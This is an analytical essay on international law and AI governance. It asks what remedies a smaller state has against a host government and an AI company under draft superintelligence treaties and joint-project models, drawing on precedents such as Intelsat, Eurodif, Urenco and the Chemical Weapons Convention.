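2. H acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If this does not settle the matter, P may ask the Council to help adjudicate, and may request an inspection at short notice.
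4. The Council may have the technical staff compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring or new restrictions, require H to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that the parties take "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

H would have to obey the first two measures, but each government could decide whether to join in sanctions or Protective Actions. Surrendering hardware goes further than the remedies in general international law because it also removes the means of committing another breach. It would be practical because Article V would already have gathered most AI chips into declared sites. That article's rule applies to any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

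The list includes neither compensation nor the deletion of a model that C has already trained. The Council could probably order deletion as a restriction on AI activities, but a treaty written with P in mind would list it explicitly. The draft also gives courts no role.

The draft offers P no remedy for breach two and could even help cause the loss. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could consolidate chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation. If H did this to C, P could hope for fair payment but could hardly object to a taking that carried out a treaty P had joined.

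### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a model

Article XI adapts three articles of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention gives a government at most ten days to answer a request for clarification, while the draft treaty allows five. According to the notes to the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, the limit is shorter because digital developments spread so quickly, and even five days may be too long.

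A country can meet a short deadline without giving a useful answer. In October 2021, 45 countries used the clarification procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within the ten days, but its reply consisted largely of questions of its own. The exchange gave those governments a formal record of Russia's evasion but very little information. P should expect a similar response if H has something to hide, though H might find it harder to evade specific technical questions about chips and electricity.

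The two treaties differ far more in how their Executive Councils are chosen and make decisions. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Council consists of 41 states that the parties elect for two-year terms. Russia failed to win re-election in November 2023. The Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and no state has a veto. A challenge inspection requested by a party goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

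The convention gives the power to recommend sanctions to the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, although Scher and colleagues attribute that power to the Council. The Conference can also suspend a member's rights on the Council's recommendation. It did so in April 2021, voting 87 to 15 to take away Syria's vote after investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. In grave cases the Conference refers the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Security Council's permanent members can veto sanctions, as Russia and China did in 2017 when sanctions were proposed against Syria over chemical weapons.

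Under the convention, P can take H to the ICJ only if H agrees. The Conference or the Council may ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises the request. The AI draft has no equivalent provision for advisory opinions. Adding one would give P a way to get a non-binding legal ruling without H's consent, provided that the requesting body did not need H's vote.

### A complaint against the United States or China

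The draft's Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical staff.

Suppose that H is the United States and that its answer to P's complaint is unconvincing. Finding a violation would then require the agreement of both China and the United States, because the draft doesn't require an accused member to abstain. The United States could block the finding and every measure that depends on it, and could also veto a pause order against C. The Director-General may be able to avoid the veto temporarily by tightening the training limits when delay would pose a security risk. Such a change takes effect immediately and lasts for thirty days before the Council has to approve it, though the draft leaves unclear whether a member could veto it sooner. In any case, a stricter limit is little use against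 a company that already ignores the existing one.

P would do better to take its evidence to China, whose inspectors must approve every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on American soil. China could hold up lawful American training until the United States dealt with C. The United States has the same power over training in China. P has no inspectors of its own, so it depends on one of the two rivals choosing to take up its complaint. That government may trade the complaint for a concession on an issue P does not care about.

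The procedure is much more promising against states without a seat on the Council. If C were a South Korean company, the United States and China might well agree to make South Korea hand over chips, and South Korea would have no vote. Enlarging the Council would not remove this inequality, because each new member could also veto findings against itself. If P obtained a seat, it could protect itself from complaints, but it would be no better able to win one against H.

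P's position could also get worse without its consent. Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement by consensus among its members, while the other parties can only make recommendations. The United States and China could therefore remove P's right to complain, and P could respond only by withdrawing, which would require it to give up or disable its larger chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues defend the structure as a reflection of power, because no agreement would work without the two leading countries. They argue that the agreement can adapt faster if few states have to approve a change, and they think the consensus rule makes the limits harder to relax under short-term pressure. They leave open which other states might negotiate a seat on the Council. Between the two leading countries, they rely less on the Council's judgments than on each side's intelligence services and the threat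 of action.

These are good reasons to think the two powers might sign, but they do not make the procedure fair to P. The draft's commentary compares the Council with the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has 35 members and no vetoes. In February 2006 that Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Barring the accused from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections, would not be enough in a council of two. It would leave China as the only judge of the United States, which no American government would accept. The rule needs a larger council, but that would weaken the two powers' control, which is meant to attract them to the treaty.

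### Protective Actions and the law on force

Article XII allows any party, including P, to take Protective Actions without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence that a state, company or other actor is trying, or is about to try, to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

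The party that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or seek regime change. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression. The Council reviews each action afterwards.

P cannot realistically bomb a data centre in the United States. But C has a data centre on P's territory, and P could seize the chips there without using force against another state. Under general international law, P would have to justify the seizure as a countermeasure. Article XII would authorise it directly and oblige H not to retaliate, although C might still have rights of its own under an investment treaty. The Council's consensus rule would also help P this time, since the United States would need China's agreement to obtain a finding against P.

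Under the same article, another party could treat P's data centre as a target if part of C's run takes place there. P can best protect itself by halting that part of the run, which Article IV already requires it to do.

Strikes on another country's territory raise a harder legal problem, because the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft cites the Charter's article on self-defence and adds that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. The usual test is that the need to act must be so urgent that it leaves no other means and no time to deliberate. It comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying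 rebels in Canada.

A training run does not easily meet this test. It uses no force, it can last for months, and nobody may know beforehand what the model will be able to do. In the closest precedent, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 to prevent Iraq from making nuclear weapons there, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

A defender of Article XII could reply that Iraq would still have had to build a bomb and use it, which left time for other measures, whereas a superintelligence might leave no later chance for self-defence. If almost every UN member joined the agreement, their shared view of self-defence would also carry weight in interpreting the Charter. This is the best legal argument for the article, but it depends on evidence that the run in question could produce a superintelligence. The parties can agree among themselves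 to presume this danger, as they do in Article II, but a court applying the Charter would want proof. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and none was a superintelligence.

Supporters could also argue that the parties have consented in advance. Consent normally makes foreign military action lawful, and a few treaties give it beforehand. The African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but the decision belongs to the assembly of all its heads of state. Article XII leaves the decision to a single government. So did the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus, which gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each a right to act alone to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops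 are still there. Lawyers still dispute whether the treaty permitted force. Under an AI treaty, H could claim that it withdrew its consent before the strike, and that the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

Article XII's legal basis is weakest against states that never joined. The draft extends Protective Actions to them and reserves large clusters of AI chips for the parties. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent. The parties may refuse to sell chips to a non-party, as governments with export controls already do, but they cannot agree among themselves to remove its protection against force.

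Scher and colleagues cite the 2006 sanctions on North Korea, imposed after it had withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a precedent for acting against a state that has left the treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and its decisions bind North Korea as a member of the UN. The example therefore supports going to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. If the Council authorised force, the parties would have little need for Article XII.

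Scher and colleagues nonetheless give practical reasons for including it. They expect governments that understood the danger to act whatever the treaty's terms, as the United States and Israel reportedly did with Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and did again with air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Most arms control treaties don't mention this possibility. Scher and colleagues prefer to state it because deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because a written article can impose limits and a review. Their examples show that states do such things, but don't establish that the law allows them. A version restricted to seizures at home, sanctions and other non-forcible measures would keep the part that P can use but weaken deterrence against a powerful H.

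### Who would decide under other drafts

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a much larger body under UN auspices. States, companies and civil society groups would vote in the organisation's General Assembly. States with advanced AI would receive 100 votes each, plus more in proportion to their technological contributions. States in a second tier would start with 50 votes each and receive more for population, and the remaining states would have 25 each. Companies and civil society would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of the weighted votes. An Executive Council of leading AI nations, companies and rotating members would decide by qualified majority, without vetoes.

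In an assembly of 190 states, with two in the top tier and thirty in the second, the basic votes add up to 5,850, and the United States and China would together hold about 3% of them. If only basic votes counted, P could easily outvote H. Christoph also caps any member or coalition at 40% of the total, which prevents one bloc from passing critical decisions alone but still lets it defeat them, because anything above a third is enough to stop a two-thirds majority. Whether P could win therefore depends on how many extra votes H received and how many allies it had. Companies would also sit on the body that enforces the rules, so C might help to judge its own case.

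Christoph's sanctions include financial penalties, restricted access to computing power and, for severe breaches, possible criminal prosecution. The Security Council would support enforcement against states that did not comply. C may pay a fine to keep its access to chips elsewhere, but if H protects C, the organisation must turn to the Security Council, where H can veto enforcement.

| Agreement | Who decides | By what vote | Possible sanctions | Could P win a finding against the US or China? |
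|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Conference of the Parties | Left to its rules of procedure | Restricted participation for expelled states | No binding finding; China has not signed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Council of 41 and Conference of all parties | Two-thirds | Loss of rights, recommended collective measures, referral to the UN | Yes, with enough votes |
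| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Initially the United States and China | Consensus | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, Protective Actions | Only if the accused agrees |
| Draft by Christoph | Assembly and Executive Council | Two-thirds of weighted votes; qualified majority in the Council | Fines, less access to computing power, prosecution | Yes, unless a large bloc stops it |

H has most reason to reject the voting rules that would help P most. Christoph accepts that states with advanced AI are unlikely to join a framework that does not protect their strategic interests. The United States met this problem in 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and insisted that no state should be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union, which then expected to lose most UN votes, refused, and the plan failed.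 The two countries did not agree on a treaty to limit even nuclear tests until 1963.

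## What rights would a member of a joint international AI project have?

A government that joins a joint AI project owns part of the developer, whereas one that has only signed a training treaty can complain about what others build. Membership can bring votes, a board seat, a share of output and profits, and technical information that an outsider would need inspectors to obtain. The founding treaty can also name a tribunal for disputes and set the terms on which a member leaves. P has to secure these rights before the project starts, while H still needs partners.

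Intelsat is the closest precedent for a joint international AI project. It built the first global system of communications satellites, and its host, the United States, was far ahead of its partners in the technology.

### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat began in 1964 with interim terms that favoured the United States. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains, votes followed expected use of the system, which gave the Americans 60.1%. New members diluted that share, but it could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For certain decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members were deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such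 a decision but not stop it.

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in February 1973 and was more favorable to smaller members. Governments joined as Parties. Each Party also signed a second, commercial agreement or named a telecommunications company to sign it. Those who signed this second agreement were called Signatories, and they provided the funding. The American Signatory was COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 act of Congress.

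Every government had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, which decided substantive matters by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The Assembly heard members' complaints, voted on amendments and could expel a government, but it had little control over the business. A Board of Governors made the decisions about satellites, contracts and budgets. Each Signatory's voting power on the Board depended on its investment, which in turn depended on how much it used the system. Small investors could still get a seat by forming a group of at least five from the same region.

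No governor could cast more than 40% of the Board's votes, and any excess went to the other governors in equal parts. If the Board could not agree unanimously, a proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. Under the first rule alone, a member with 40% of the votes could have blocked any proposal. Under the second, it needed three other governors to join it in blocking one, so the United States could not veto a proposal that all its partners supported.

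Intelsat had to offer its services to all parts of the world without discrimination and charge every customer the same rate for the same type of use. Signatories got their capital back with a return that the Board set close to world interest rates, plus an allowance for risk. They could use inventions from Intelsat's work free of charge for the satellite system and on fair terms for other purposes. These financial and technical rules are in the Operating Agreement, printed in English in the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus (1998).

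Equal access would probably be worth more to P than dividends. If P's hospitals run on the project's models and H reserves the best ones for its own agencies, P could claim a breach without proving that H had expropriated anything. But P might not be compensated for the interruption. Intelsat's Operating Agreement barred Signatories from suing the organization or one another over services that were late, faulty or unavailable. An AI project would want similar protection from claims over ordinary outages, so P should insist on an exception for a deliberate cut-off.

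### Arbitration and exit

Intelsat's members accepted compulsory arbitration. If two governments, or a government and Intelsat, could not settle a legal dispute within a reasonable time, it had to go to a tribunal of three. One side could not prevent this by refusing to take part:

1. The complaining government sent the other side a statement of its case and named one arbitrator.
2. The other side had 60 days to name a second. If it failed to, the chairman of a standing panel of eleven legal experts, whom the Assembly had chosen, did so instead.
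3. The two arbitrators had 30 days to pick a president from the panel. If they could not agree, either of them could ask the chairman, who had ten days to choose.

P could therefore expect a tribunal to be formed in a little over three months, even if H was hostile. The tribunal could order the members to hand over information, propose interim measures, and decide the case even if one side did not take part. Its decisions were binding on the parties, and it could annul acts of Intelsat's organs that broke the agreements.

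The procedure had gaps. A government could not force another country's Signatory to arbitrate, so P as a Party could not have pursued COMSAT without COMSAT's consent, although P's own Signatory could have done so under the Operating Agreement. The tribunal could also only "indicate" interim measures. The ICJ's statute uses the same verb, which caused a disagreement over whether such measures are binding that the Court settled only in 2001. An AI treaty should therefore say that interim orders are binding.

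A government could withdraw simply by giving notice. It lost its votes immediately and ceased to be a Party three months later. Leaving did not release it from a case already before a tribunal, but a dispute that arose after it had left could go to arbitration only with its agreement. If an AI project had similar terms and H announced that it was leaving, P would have to file its claim within the three months to be sure it could go to arbitration without H's agreement.

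A departing Signatory received its share of Intelsat's book value, which was roughly what the assets had cost, minus depreciation and debts. Intelsat paid in instalments, with interest, over roughly the period in which it repaid the remaining Signatories' capital. The formula suited satellites, which wear out, but it could pay a member leaving an AI project far less than its share was worth. Suppose the project has spent $200 billion on assets, written off $120 billion of that and owes $20 billion. Its book value is $60 billion, so P would receive $3 billion for its 5% share. If investors would pay $2 trillion for the project because they expect its models to transform the economy soon, P's share would fetch $100 billion on the market. H could then profit by making membership so unpleasant that P left. A fair price would need an independent valuation, and P would also want to keep access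 to the models it had helped to pay for. Intelsat's terms offer some support for continued access, since they let a departing Signatory keep rights that it had already acquired and had not been compensated for.

Intelsat's Assembly could also expel a government that had broken the agreement. Because each country had one vote, two-thirds of the members could in principle have expelled the United States. It is hard to imagine them doing so, since Intelsat had its headquarters in Washington and American rockets launched its satellites. Expelling H from an AI project might only free H from its obligations and leave it with the data centres on its soil.

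### When the United States licensed competitors

The founders had wanted a single global system, and members promised to consult Intelsat before setting up a rival international service. Under Article XIV(d), a government had to supply the relevant information and let the Assembly consider whether the new system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and would avoid "significant economic harm" to it. The Assembly had six months to respond with recommendations. Systems a country built solely for national security were exempt.

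On 28 November 1984, President Reagan (1984) determined that separate systems were "required in the national interest", and said that the United States would consult Intelsat about them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, conditionally licensed three companies in July 1985. It had already found reasonable assurance against significant economic harm to Intelsat, one of the questions that the treaty gave to the Assembly.

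The United States took some care over its obligations. Each licence was conditional on a foreign government authorising the system and joining the consultation with Intelsat. The new companies also could not carry ordinary international telephone traffic, which was Intelsat's main business. Congress wrote the treaty into law, and the U.S. Code (2011) still contained the rule that a rival system could operate only if the United States had met its obligations under Article XIV(d).

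Intelsat spent two years lobbying against the policy in Washington and urged its members not to approve any rivals. James Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act* described the members' approval as a requirement of Article XIV(d), but the article required only consultation, so a government could consult and then ignore the advice without breaching it. PanAmSat, an American company that the new policy made possible, launched its first satellite in June 1988.

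Another member might have argued that the policy violated the duty to act consistently with the treaty's principles, including the aim of a single global system. The claim would have been weak, because the treaty provided a procedure for separate systems. The lesson for P is that its agreement would need a promise not to compete to give members a claim they could take to a tribunal, since a promise to consult only protects them from surprise.

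Foreign governments had one source of leverage. An international satellite link needs a station at each end, so an American company could not serve a country without its government's permission. A rival AI company in H, however, does not need foreign governments' permission to train a model or sell it at home.

Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables also took business from Intelsat, and the members privatised it in 2001. A small treaty body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), remained to ensure that the new company kept providing global service without discrimination. The members also kept an interest in the orbital positions and radio frequencies they had built up together, but the company used them under national licences. In 2006, ITSO had to petition the FCC to attach the treaty's principles to Intelsat's licences and to bind any successor (ITSO 2006).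 ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) says the organisation's main weakness is that it has to negotiate its funding with the company it supervises.

The members then tried to strengthen their protection with an amendment covering cases in which the company gave up a position, misused it or went bankrupt. According to ITSO (2026), the national administration responsible for the position at 177 degrees east asked to cancel it four days before the amendment took effect. Members of an AI project could have similar trouble protecting their rights if they sold the project to investors and relied on an underfunded supervisor to protect those rights.

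### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", run by a coalition of mainly democratic countries. It would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China and others could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would own the resulting models. Members would stop frontier training outside the project. However, the draft treaty in the appendix would let them exceed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with the project's approval and oversight. That threshold is a thousand times higher than the one for the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft.

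Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries could shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing everything once AGI exists. They give members physical leverage rather than a legal right, and they appear mostly in the main proposal. The draft treaty splits the computing power between countries but does not mention the shutdown switches or the divided weights.

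The draft treaty contains no arbitration clause, no role for a court and no terms for withdrawal, expulsion or payment on exit. Forethought calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, so the omissions may be unintentional. They are still serious, because a member that lost a vote, or saw the host ignore one, would have nowhere to take its case. Forethought's earlier study of Intelsat also left open how to make members keep their commitments once one of them has a decisive advantage.

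A member would have to rely on its votes, which would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and all countries "in good standing" would share 10%. A country is in good standing if it has not trained large models without permission or attacked a member. Later investors, including companies and individuals, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote.

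Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone and the holders of the other 48% could not block them. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include the choice of developer, limits on what values the AI may have, the deployment of a model, the release of its weights, amendments to the treaty and enforcement. If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. Its partners need more than 33.3 of their 48 points, or about 70% of their combined votes, to block one. The eight other founders hold 15 points, so they could not block one by themselves. If P had bought 5%, it would need allies with more than 28 points.

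Under Forethought's plan, the United States would need about 31% of its partners' votes. That is close to the proportion under the 1964 arrangement, when it needed 12.5 of the 39.9 points its partners held.

The calculation changes if some of the equity carries no votes. Investors would buy the last 23% in stages, so nobody would hold it at the start, and companies might hold it later. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, but it doesn't make clear whether non-members could vote with the 10% reserved for countries in good standing.

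| Which equity carries votes | Total votes | US share | What others need to block a two-thirds decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | More than 33.3 of their 48 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | More than 30 of their 38 |
| All except the 23% for later investors | 77 | 67.5% | Impossible |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Impossible |

The United States could therefore make even major decisions alone in the project's first years, when it would choose the developer and settle the AI's values. It would have two-thirds of the votes cast if at least 22 of the 23 percentage points reserved for later investors were unsold or in private hands. Forethought presumably did not intend this, since it describes the two-thirds rule as a meaningful constraint on American power. The drafters could prevent it by fixing the American share at 52%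 of the votes cast, or by borrowing Intelsat's cap and distributing the excess to the other members.

The main proposal has a better safeguard, which the draft treaty leaves out. Major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, with one vote each, so any four could block a decision. If the eight smaller founders held equal stakes, four of them would together hold only 7.5% of the equity. This rule would protect a founder more than any likely change in the percentages, but it would not protect a country that joined later.

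Even the headcount rule can only block action by the project. If P accuses the United States of breaking the treaty, enforcement is a major decision, and the United States' 52% of the vote is more than enough to defeat it. Approval of training outside the project is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently use its own majority to let an American company exceed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. It let companies compete with Intelsat in a similar way, but there it had to hear an assembly's advice first. P's main protection would be the oversight that the draft requires for such runs, but the same majority would presumably decide how strict that oversight was.

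A country outside the project would have little equity or influence. Countries would share 10% of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. With about 190 countries, one with 50 million people would get roughly 0.06% of the equity. That share would be far below the 1% of investment that earns a board seat, and the members could vote to revoke the country's good standing.

### Iran's stake in Eurodif

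Eurodif, a company based in France that enriched uranium for nuclear power stations, shows what can happen to a foreign partner whose relations with the host collapse. Iran indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif through its 40% share of Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that held 25% of Eurodif, according to figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. Belgium, Italy and Spain also held shares.

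In return, Iran was entitled to 10% of the enriched uranium. It lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, guaranteed by the French state, and in 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association. The plant began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's Islamic Revolution. That June, the new government announced that it was abandoning its nuclear programme and would stop buying enriched uranium, as *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* records.

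Iran therefore broke off the deal first, which makes it a less sympathetic claimant than P would be. Iran wanted its loan back with interest. Eurodif and other French companies wanted compensation for the cancelled contracts, and asked the French courts to freeze Iran's repayments. *Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) summarises the legal questions. Iran invoked state immunity, the rule that limits suits against a foreign state and seizure of its property, and the companies replied that the nuclear deal was a commercial activity. Firms in the host country, France, could pursue Iran's money at home because Iran had already sent it there.

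Arbitration was available, but the parties had spread the deal over several contracts. According to a judgment of the Paris Court of Appeal (1986), the $1 billion loan and the agreement distributing rights to the uranium both provided for arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, but an amendment of April 1978, which transferred those rights to other public bodies on each side, had no arbitration clause. More than seven years after the break, the two sides were still arguing over which tribunal could hear which claims.

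Political negotiations moved faster. In October 1986 the French and Iranian governments initialled an agreement on the loan, and French officials hoped that Iran would then help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. France repaid $330 million. In May 1987 Iran's parliament approved sending the rest of the loan dispute to international arbitration, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987).

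In a separate case over cancelled nuclear power stations, arbitrators in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay three French companies about $716 million (MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute*, October 1991). France and Iran had nearly reached a general settlement that July, but Iran made a late request for enriched uranium. France reportedly refused because Iran had no working nuclear power station, and the foreign ministers could not sign (Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*).

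The two governments settled at the end of 1991. Iran recovered a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and the French firms received compensation. Iran never received any fuel from Eurodif. By 1991, American consumer prices were about two and a half times what they had been in 1975, the year of the loan contract, so the money Iran recovered was worth less than what it had lent.

P could expect a similar pattern in breach two. A host may eventually repay a guaranteed loan with an arbitration clause, particularly if it wants something in return. A right to a share of the output is much weaker when the only plant is on the host's territory and the host considers the product dangerous in the partner's hands. A settlement that took twelve years would also be useless to P, because the AI models it had paid for would be obsolete long before then. P would do better to pay in instalments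 as it received access, and to put every contract under one arbitration clause.

### Urenco's three vetoes

Urenco, another uranium enrichment company, gave its partners much stronger protection. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to create it in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and two German utilities own the rest. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the company on matters such as exports, secrecy and technology transfer. The committee decides unanimously, so each government has a veto regardless of what the shareholders want.

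The veto has had practical effects. In the late 1970s, Dutch objections delayed a contract to supply Brazil, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country also has a Urenco plant on its territory, so if one government had left, the other two would still have had centrifuges and people who knew how to run them. Iran had invested in Eurodif, but it had no plant of its own and its stake was far too small to control the company.

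This arrangement would be hard to apply to an AI project, because the three governments were roughly equal and each brought its own technology. H would see little reason to give P an equal veto if H's companies supplied nearly all the expertise. P's bargaining position is better if it supplies something H can't easily replace. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Vetoes can also cause paralysis. In a safety emergency, P may not want the project to need every founder's consent to stop a run. A treaty could require unanimity to release a model's weights but let a minority order a pause.

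Sharing the technology with members creates a risk that it will leak. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the Urenco programme, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them in its nuclear weapons programme. The risk may be greater for AI because model weights are much easier to copy than centrifuges.

### Would company law serve a member better?

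Bostrom thinks that a joint project would be slower to establish than a company, and that a purpose-built treaty organisation would be less tested than corporate law and property rights. His preferred model, OGI, would let P buy shares in an existing company. Delaware courts regularly decide shareholder disputes, so a buyer can find out beforehand roughly what its shares entitle it to, whereas no court has interpreted the founding treaty of an AGI project. Bostrom also worries that an international staff would make secrets harder to keep, and Khan's case supports this concern.

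Intelsat's history only partly answers the point about speed. The United States passed its satellite law in August 1962 and reached an interim agreement two years later by negotiating with a small group of allies and postponing the difficult questions. The permanent terms took four years, from the opening of talks in February 1969 to February 1973. Even two years is long enough for an AI company to release several generations of models.

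Bostrom concedes that an Intelsat-style project would have some advantages over a corporation. Governments might consider it more legitimate than a foreign company, and it could spare them the host country's taxes. A company pays taxes mainly to its home country, whereas Intelsat's members exempted it from income tax in all their territories.

The main difficulty with shares is that they give P no say over H. P's 5% lets it vote on C's directors and perhaps sue them, but gives it no claim against H if H orders C to cut off foreign customers. In a joint project, H is a party to the founding treaty, so P can bring a claim directly against it if the treaty provides for arbitration. Without an arbitration clause, P would be little better off than a minority shareholder in a project where H holds 52% of the votes.

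Bostrom answers that private ownership would restrain H, because influential people in H would lose money if it seized C. The history of COMSAT, which held the American stake in Intelsat, gives some reason to doubt this. American telecommunications companies and members of the public owned COMSAT's shares and so had a financial interest in Intelsat's success, but the US government still licensed competitors to Intelsat. Licensing competitors was milder than confiscation, and shareholders would presumably fight harder against losing everything. But other American companies stood to gain from the licensing, and some of C's domestic rivals might likewise gain from its seizure.

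Bostrom notes that the two approaches are compatible, since a company could begin under ordinary corporate law and governments could add a treaty later. P would then own shares in C and have H's promise not to interfere with C.

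## Can a government bind itself to leave an AI company alone?

H could make this promise in a speech, a statute, a contract or a treaty. The form determines who can sue, in which court and for what, and under some forms P has no claim. The promise also has to hold when H most wants to break it, which Bostrom calls an assurance problem. Before they buy, investors need reasonable confidence that the host will still respect their property once the company has become enormously valuable or central to national security.

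### What the host would promise

An assurance of autonomy is a government's promise not to nationalise or commandeer an AI company, impose special taxes on it or force out its foreign shareholders. Bostrom suggests that American leaders give this assurance when the company starts out, repeat it from time to time, and ideally write it into laws and treaties. The company could also copy oil and mining firms that operate in unstable countries, for example by holding some of its intellectual property through companies overseas.

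Bostrom wants these assurances partly to attract investors, especially from countries on bad terms with the United States. He also hopes they will reduce international rivalry. A government that owns part of the leading American company, and expects to keep its share, has somewhat less reason to race against that company or sabotage it.

Ordinary political protection may not be enough for an AI company. American defence contractors are also exposed to government control, and they defend themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be more vulnerable because it might make huge profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs elsewhere.

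A government's promise to leave an AI company alone would have to cover several kinds of action, as events in 2026 show. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). That Cold War statute lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. Such an order would commandeer the company without changing who owns it. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June, export restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

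Anthropic cited all three of these later actions to prospective investors and warned that similar ones could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company's IPO filing includes possible nationalisation among its political risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

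The June restrictions are the most worrying for P. An assurance of autonomy would not have forbidden them, so the United States could have fully honored one and still cut off P's hospitals. Bostrom accepts that a host may restrict sales of powerful AI abroad for security reasons. The assurance therefore protects P mainly as a shareholder, and P needs a separate promise of access to protect it as a customer.

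### Speeches and statutes

A president's pledge to leave C alone can bind the United States under international law, even though P cannot enforce it in an American court. In 1974 the ICJ held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because its president and ministers had publicly announced that the tests would end. France had signed nothing, and no other government had offered anything in return.

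The Court looks for an intention to be bound and does not find one easily. In 1986 a chamber of the ICJ refused to hold Mali to a remark its president had made to a news agency about accepting a ruling on Mali's border with Burkina Faso. If H's president says that America respects private property, P has no claim. P would have a much better case if the president formally announced to other governments, by name, that the United States undertakes not to nationalise C. P would still need a court with jurisdiction over H, but even without one, if H broke a binding pledge, P would have the breach it needs to justify countermeasures.

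A statute binds officials for as long as it lasts. If the president seizes C after Congress has forbidden it, C can ask a court to stop the seizure, which is better for C than being compensated afterwards. C might not need the statute. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

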